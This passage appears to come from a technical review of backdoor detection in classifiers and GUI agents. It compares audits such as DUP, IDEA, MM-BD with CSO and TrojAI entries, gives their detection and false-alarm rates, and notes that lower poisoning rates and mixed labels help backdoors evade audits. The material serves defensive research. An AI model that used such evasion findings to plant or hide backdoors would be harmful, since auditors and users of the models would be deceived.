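*DUP*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Hu, Ding and colleagues, does report error rates, but for models that classify text. Its detector combines two measurements. The first is how far an input's features lie from the clean average in the three layers that best separate the classes. The second is how closely the steps from one layer to the next follow a single line. To calculate it, Hu and colleagues stack the steps into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much the steps spread along each of several directions. They then divide the largest value by the sum of all of them. The ratio is 0.3 for values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and 0.7 for values of 7, 1, 1 and 1. A high ratio means the steps run mostly along one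 line, which they take as a sign of a trigger.

The detector's threshold was set on clean text so that it would stop about 5% of clean inputs. Averaged over three data sets, four language models and four kinds of trigger, the detector stopped 5.90% of clean inputs and missed 6.34% of triggered ones. STRIP missed 85% of triggered inputs on the same tests.

The detector's performance varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. In BERT, a widely used language model, trained here to classify film reviews, the detector caught every input whose trigger was a rare word or a fixed sentence. It missed 32% of inputs when the trigger was a biblical style of writing and 44% when it was a particular sentence structure. These last two triggers add no telltale word, so they are perhaps the nearest equivalent in text to an image change that a viewer overlooks. The poisoning rate was 20%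 throughout, which should have made the backdoors easy to learn. For the sentence-structure trigger in BERT, adding the second measurement raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.903.

An auditor of image classifiers can use the idea but not the error rates, because a text trigger changes words or grammar and has no opacity or L2 size to compare with those of a faint pixel pattern.

### Screening an agent's screen

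Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, extend run-time screening to agents that operate graphical interfaces. Such an agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and responds with an action such as a click. A backdoored agent can follow instructions until a trigger image appears on the screen, and then click where the attacker wants.

Their method, IDEA, rests on the idea that the instruction should decide what a clean agent does. For a step that looks unusual inside the model, it makes two kinds of change. It replaces the instruction with others, such as a request to click a different button, and measures how far the model's internal state moves. It also blurs parts of the screen one at a time and measures the same thing. A trigger can reveal itself because the instruction has too little influence or because one region has too much. Let v be how far the instruction's influence falls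 below that in comparable clean steps, and u how far the strongest region's influence rises above it, both in standard deviations. The score is

√(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

In one example, u is 1.35 and v is 3.63, which gives a score of about 3.9. Negative values count as zero, so a normal value for one cannot cancel an abnormal value for the other.

They calibrated the threshold on clean steps for a false positive rate of 1% and tested five backdoors in a vision-language model with three billion parameters. IDEA caught between 89.8% and 100% of the steps on which a backdoor fired, with measured false positive rates of 0.6% to 0.8%. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would therefore stop unnecessarily six to eight times a day. In a separate comparison, STRIP caught one trigger, an icon in the corner, 93.7% of the time, but caught no other trigger more than 16.9% of the time. SCALE-UP flagged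 nothing.

Their controls show that IDEA's alarms depend on whether a backdoor fires, largely regardless of which backdoor the trigger belongs to. This is the right behaviour for a company running the agent, because a trigger that does nothing needs no response. When they showed a trigger to a model without a backdoor, IDEA raised alarms about as often as on clean screens. When they showed backdoored models triggers from other backdoors, the models ignored most of them and IDEA's alarms stayed near their usual rate. But one model had learned to click on an icon that also appeared in another backdoor's trigger. It clicked inside that trigger on 89.9% of steps, and IDEA raised an alarm on 89.6%.

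Kou and colleagues do not show that any of these triggers is low-power. Most are plainly visible icons or banners. The closest is an icon repeated over the whole screen at 15% opacity, which can change a pixel value by up to 38 out of 255, more than ten times the chessboard's 3/255. It was also the hardest of the five to detect. IDEA caught 89.8% of steps with this trigger, and a simple check of how far the model's internal state lay from the clean average caught 89.1%. At a stricter false positive target of 0.5%, the simple check caught 71.3% and IDEA caught 56.9%.

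## How often audits catch subtle backdoors

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare, because most research groups test their own audit on their own backdoored networks. Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, PT-RED, MM-BD, MM-BD with their CSO penalty, and other audits on the same networks. They made detection difficult by poisoning only as many training images as each trigger needed to work. An opaque 3×3 patch, for instance, needed only 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

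The researchers used CIFAR-10, German traffic signs in 43 classes, and 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each data set, they trained ten clean networks and, for each trigger, another ten with a backdoor and a randomly chosen target class. Five random starts on each of ten networks made 50 trials, as in the tests of CSO's settings. A trial on a backdoored network counted as a success only if the audit flagged the network and named the right target class. An audit that flagged every CIFAR-10 network and guessed the class at random would score about 10%.

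### Faint triggers on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for all-to-one backdoors. The last row is the share of trials in which the audit correctly passed a clean network, so 96% there means a false positive rate of 4%.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque 3×3 patch | 0.1% | 90% | 0% | 82% | 92% |
| Chessboard, 3/255 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
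| Single pixel, 75/255 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch at 20% opacity | 5% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Warp | 5% | 26% | 46% | 90% | 88% |
| Colour quantisation | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| None (clean networks passed) | 0% | 72% | 62% | 86% | 96% |

All four audits found the chessboard and single-pixel triggers in every trial, although both have an L2 size of only about 0.5. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD missed colour quantisation every time, and it also limits how far any pixel value can move. The small size of a pixel change therefore did not by itself determine whether an audit found the trigger.

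The attack success rate did not determine how often the audits found a backdoor either. The quantisation trigger worked on 99.6% of images and the opaque patch on 99.9%, yet every audit except PT-RED found the patch far more often. PT-RED's additive search is poorly suited to patches. The warp had the lowest success rate of the six triggers, at 84.5%, but MM-BD still found it in 90% of trials.

The rows do not show how weakening a trigger affects detection, because the poisoning rates differ too. The faint 3×3 patch needed 50 times as many poisoned images as the opaque one to work reliably, and three of the four audits found the faint patch more often. The extra poisoned images may have made up for the lower opacity, or the lower opacity may have made no difference.

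Two other audits in the comparison found backdoors but also flagged many clean networks. BTI-DBF identified the right target for every chessboard, single-pixel and faint-patch trigger, but at that setting it also flagged every clean network in every trial. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 60% of the clean networks and found only 60% of the chessboard triggers. UNICORN flagged 48% of clean networks and found between 34% and 76% of the backdoors, depending on the trigger.

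### The order reverses on traffic signs

On the other two data sets, the chessboard became much harder to find and colour quantisation easier.

| Trigger and data set | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chessboard, traffic signs | 1.1% | 90% | 78% | 10% | 48% |
| Chessboard, TinyImageNet | 3% | 74% | 88% | 28% | 48% |
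| Quantisation, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Quantisation, traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantisation, TinyImageNet | 1% | 30% | 0% | 62% | 100% |

MM-BD found every chessboard backdoor on CIFAR-10 but only one in ten on traffic signs, where the poisoning rate was more than twice as high. For colour quantisation, the poisoning rate and the type of network were the same on all three data sets, so the difference in detection must come from the images or from how well the network learned the trigger. The colour quantisation backdoor worked best on CIFAR-10, where the audits did worst. On traffic signs it worked only 81% of the time, and three of the four audits caught it in every trial.

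Yang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It may occur because traffic signs have large areas of flat colour, where a loss of shades leaves a more regular mark than in photographs of animals, but nobody has tested this. Because of the reversal, an auditor can't apply a detection rate measured on one kind of image to another, even when the trigger and audit are the same.

False alarm rates also varied by dataset. Neural Cleanse flagged 28% of clean networks on CIFAR-10, 38% on traffic signs and 90% on TinyImageNet, so its 74% detection rate for the TinyImageNet chessboard is weak evidence that it can detect that trigger. PT-RED flagged 58% of the clean traffic-sign networks but none of the clean TinyImageNet ones. With the CSO penalty added, PT-RED detected all the chessboard, faint-patch and few-pixel triggers on TinyImageNet, again with no false alarms. It was therefore better than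 MM-BD with CSO at detecting the faint chessboard, but it found only 12% of the quantisation backdoors and 48% of the warps. An auditor who does not know the trigger's form would have to run both methods, which would add the false alarms of one to those of the other.

### Less poisoning and fewer source classes

UNICORN's developers reported that it detected 95% of patch backdoors planted with 5% poisoning. Yang and colleagues found that it detected 54% with 0.1% poisoning. For BTI-DBF, the corresponding figures are 100% and 72%. Each comparison uses results from two papers, so the networks and trigger details may differ as well as the poisoning rate.

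In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for colour quantisation on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 10%. MM-BD's detection rate rose from 0% to 66%, and that of MM-BD with CSO rose from 36% to 88%. For the warp, they only doubled the poisoning rate, from 5% to 10%, and both detection rates rose by eight percentage points. An attacker can therefore make the same trigger harder to find by poisoning fewer images, as long as the backdoor still works.

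The next table covers one-to-one backdoors on CIFAR-10. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for ordinary dirty-label poisoning and the second is for mixed labels, where the training set also contains some triggered images with correct labels so that the network learns to redirect only the source class.

| Trigger | Share mislabelled | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
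| Opaque 3×3 patch | 0.1% | 94%, 48% | 10%, 12% | 66%, 40% | 96%, 70% |
| Chessboard | 0.2% | 70%, 42% | 100%, 90% | 32%, 0% | 78%, 66% |
| Single pixel | 3% | 78%, 10% | 100%, 84% | 68%, 20% | 100%, 94% |
| 3×3 patch at 20% opacity | 2% | 60%, 48% | 90%, 78% | 52%, 12% | 84%, 78% |
| Warp | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Colour quantisation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |

The warp gives the clearest evidence that fewer source classes make detection harder. Its poisoning rate was 5% in both tables, but MM-BD found it in 90% of trials with nine source classes and in none with one. MM-BD's detection rate for the single pixel also fell, from 100% to 68%, even though the one-to-one version had six times as much poisoned data. For the opaque patch, which had a poisoning rate of 0.1% in both cases, MM-BD again did worse with one source class, but the other three audits did slightly better. PT-RED, which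 uses a pairwise search, found the one-to-one chessboard and single pixel in every trial.

Mixed labels lowered the detection rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons in the table. With mixed labels, MM-BD with CSO did best on the single pixel, at 94%, and MM-BD alone detected none of the chessboard backdoors. In the hardest version that Yang and colleagues tried, MM-BD with CSO found the patch in only 46% of trials. That audit's detection rate for the mixed-label patch also varied by network, at 70% in ResNet-18, 36% in VGG-16 (an older and larger convolutional network) and 20% in a vision transformer.

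Mixed labels probably make backdoors harder to find by removing evidence the audits depend on. With ordinary labels, the chessboard sent 58% of triggered images from unintended classes to the target, compared with 24% with mixed labels. The warp and colour quantisation were even more selective without mixed labels, at 4% and 3%, and they were also the hardest one-to-one backdoors to find. But selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed-label single pixel was just as selective, at 4%, and MM-BD with CSO nearly always found it.

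Against backdoors designed to evade detection, MM-BD with CSO succeeded in at least 90% of trials in two tests aimed at CSO's assumptions, and in 60% and 40% of trials in two others.

### What ten networks can establish

An audit that finds ten backdoors out of ten may still miss many in the long run. If its true detection rate is p, it finds all ten with probability p¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.74, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 74%. By the same calculation, an audit that finds none of ten could have a true detection rate of up to about 26%.

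Fifty successes with fifty different networks would raise the bound to 94%, but the 50 trials in these tables come from ten networks, each audited from five random starts. Repeating the audit on the same network shows how much the result depends on the random start. If all five runs on a network agree, the last four add nothing to what the auditor knows about other networks.

On the CIFAR-10 patch, MM-BD scored 82% and MM-BD with CSO scored 92%, a gap of five trials. Each network contributes five trials, so a single network could account for the difference. PT-RED scored 0% on the patch and 100% on the chessboard, a gap far too large to be chance. CSO's advantage over plain MM-BD is more convincing than it would be from any one row, since it appears for most triggers and on all three data sets.

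The false positive rates come from equally few networks. The 4% for MM-BD with CSO on CIFAR-10 is two alarms in 50 trials on ten clean networks. The all-to-one and one-to-one comparisons report the same clean results, so the second table adds no evidence. Even if no clean network had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

These bounds also depend on the tested networks resembling those an auditor will meet. All ten networks in a group shared a training recipe, whereas a model from an online repository could have a different design, different training data or far more fine-tuning.

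### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 models, of which 1% have a patch backdoor. The 1% is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The CIFAR-10 rates for the patch would then give these results:

| | MM-BD with CSO | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found, out of 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 396 | 2,772 |
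| Share of alarms that are correct | 19% | 3% |

MM-BD with CSO and Neural Cleanse find almost the same number of backdoors, but an alarm from MM-BD with CSO is about six times as likely to be correct. The share of correct alarms would be slightly higher for both audits if the auditor also counted backdoored models flagged for the wrong class. If 10% of the models had backdoors, 72% of alarms from MM-BD with CSO would be correct, compared with 26% of those from Neural Cleanse.

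The false positive rate is also the least precisely measured number in the experiments. If the true rate for MM-BD with CSO were 26% instead of 4%, the share of its alarms that are correct would fall from 19% to about 3%. For half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of models have backdoors, the false positive rate would have to be just under 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, a researcher would have to test about 300 clean networks without a false alarm, but Yang and colleagues tested only ten per data set.

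An auditor can learn very little from a pass. If the 100 backdoored models all had the quantisation trigger, MM-BD with CSO would miss 64 of them and correctly pass 9,504 clean models. The chance that a model has a backdoor would fall only from 1% before the audit to 0.67% after a pass. If they all had the patch instead, it would fall to 0.08%.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tests detectors more independently. Government and university testers built clean and backdoored models, kept some secret, and ran the competing teams' detectors on those (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). This prevented the teams from tuning a detector directly on the test models, which researchers can do when they evaluate their own audit.

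The scores are AUROCs, as for the run-time screens, but here the detectors classify whole models instead of inputs. In the four image-classification rounds between June 2020 and February 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.91 to 0.93, while another team's scored 0.61 to 0.71 in the three rounds where it has a listed result. In the September 2022 round, the listed trigger-inversion detector scored 0.86, and a different team's detectors averaged 0.96. By the bell-curve estimate used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would find about 63% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%. That is lower than much of the CIFAR-10 table, even though the TrojAI triggers were mostly conspicuous.

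The teams also received training sets of models labelled as clean or backdoored, which a buyer lacks. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors had adapted to the particular round. One team's detectors did well on models from December 2020 but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. In September 2022, detectors correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. The lower accuracy could be because an audit that looks for an outlying class has fewer classes to compare.

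The programme's image classifiers sorted synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or a filter, like those in photo apps, that changed the colours of the whole picture. Many backdoors worked on only one source class, and the testers often put the trigger on correctly labelled images from other classes, so mixed labels among triggered images were common in the competition.

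In the September 2022 round, accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when the model had no filter trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a change to the whole image is easier to detect than a local one. Yang and colleagues' results only partly agree. The chessboard and colour quantisation triggers both cover the whole image, but audits of CIFAR-10 networks always found one and hardly ever found the other.

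### Trigger size in TrojAI

TrojAI recorded trigger size in two rounds on object detection, where a model must locate and name the objects in a picture. In the August 2022 round, detectors were right 89.4% of the time when the trigger's maximum size was below 0.06 (apparently 6% of the object that carried it) and 78.1% of the time when it was larger. These figures come from a table by Reese and colleagues, although they write that bigger triggers tended to make identification easy.

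The table is weak evidence for either view. Its 770 results for smaller triggers and 4,269 for larger ones come from running 70 detectors on the same models. Dividing by 70 gives about 11 models with smaller triggers and 61 with larger ones. The stated margins of error, about two percentage points for smaller triggers and one for larger ones, are much too narrow because they were calculated as if every result were independent. In the February 2023 round, trigger size made almost no difference to the best team's detectors, but two weaker teams' detectors seemed to do worse on small triggers.

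The programme's findings on the share of poisoned data are no clearer. For the image-classification round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues report that detection became harder as more of the training data carried the trigger, but they later list a low share among the things that made it harder. Their analysis covered about 300 models, while the settings could be combined in some 900 million ways. Yang and colleagues give better evidence because they varied the poisoning rate deliberately.

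TrojAI also tested detectors on unreliable backdoors, which work only some of the time, but it did so only for language models and not for images. Detectors for models that answer questions about a text did nearly as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones, with a median loss in AUROC of less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors with perfect scores on reliable backdoors did worse on 12 models with less reliable ones, and the worst of the four performed at about chance level.

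### Changing only the strength

None of the large comparisons varies a trigger's strength while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show whether fainter triggers are harder to detect. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence and lists five poisoning rates, four models and four data sets, but it does not list trigger strength as a setting. In their 2026 CLIP study, Jindal and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.973 for their own audit, 0.687 for the search that Tao and colleagues developed, and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. But they planted each trigger at only one strength, using default settings with 10% poisoning for three triggers and a fixed limit of 4/255 for the fourth.

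Some smaller experiments vary the trigger's size or strength, but they don't show how well audits catch subtle triggers without the training data. Neural Cleanse's developers enlarged a conspicuous trigger, an opaque square, until the audit missed it. Xiang and colleagues varied the brightness of a single pixel, but the blurring check they tested needs the training data.

One pair of results from Yang and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of trigger opacity, although the study wasn't designed to do so. They planted backdoors with seven source classes in traffic-sign classifiers, using a 3×3 patch with a random pattern that was either opaque or at 20% opacity. The type of network and the poisoning rate were the same in both cases.

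| Audit | Opaque | 20% opacity | Opaque, mixed labels | 20% opacity, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 60% | 44% | 58% |
| PT-RED | 22% | 56% | 18% | 30% |
| MM-BD | 70% | 52% | 40% | 68% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 92% | 100% | 58% | 92% |

With ordinary labels, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD had more trouble finding the fainter patch than the opaque one, while the other two audits found it more easily. But the two backdoors also differed in how selective they were. The opaque patch sent 99% of triggered images from unintended classes to the target, and the faint one sent 11%. Mixed labels allow a fairer comparison because these shares were closer, at 7% and 2%. With mixed labels, all four audits found the fainter patch more often. The backdoors worked almost equally well, on 99% and 96% of images.

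This is a reason to doubt that lower opacity alone protects a backdoor, but not a strong one. There were only ten networks at each opacity, so a gap of 34 points amounts to three or four networks. The four audits also examined the same networks, so their results are not independent. In one test with a trigger designed to defeat CSO, Yang and colleagues varied opacity over a wider range. The detection rate was 100% at 20% opacity and 90% at 80%, but making that trigger more opaque also strengthened the features meant to mislead the audit.

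A proper experiment would have to account for the links between trigger strength, poisoning rate and attack success. If researchers weaken a chessboard trigger from 3/255 to 1/255 and keep the poisoning rate fixed, the backdoor may work less often. If they poison more images to compensate, the higher poisoning rate may itself make the backdoor easier for the audit to find. They would therefore need to test several strengths at each of several poisoning rates and report the attack success rate for every combination. They would also need many more networks. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true detection rate of 90% from one of 70% at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to train about 62 backdoored networks for each combination.
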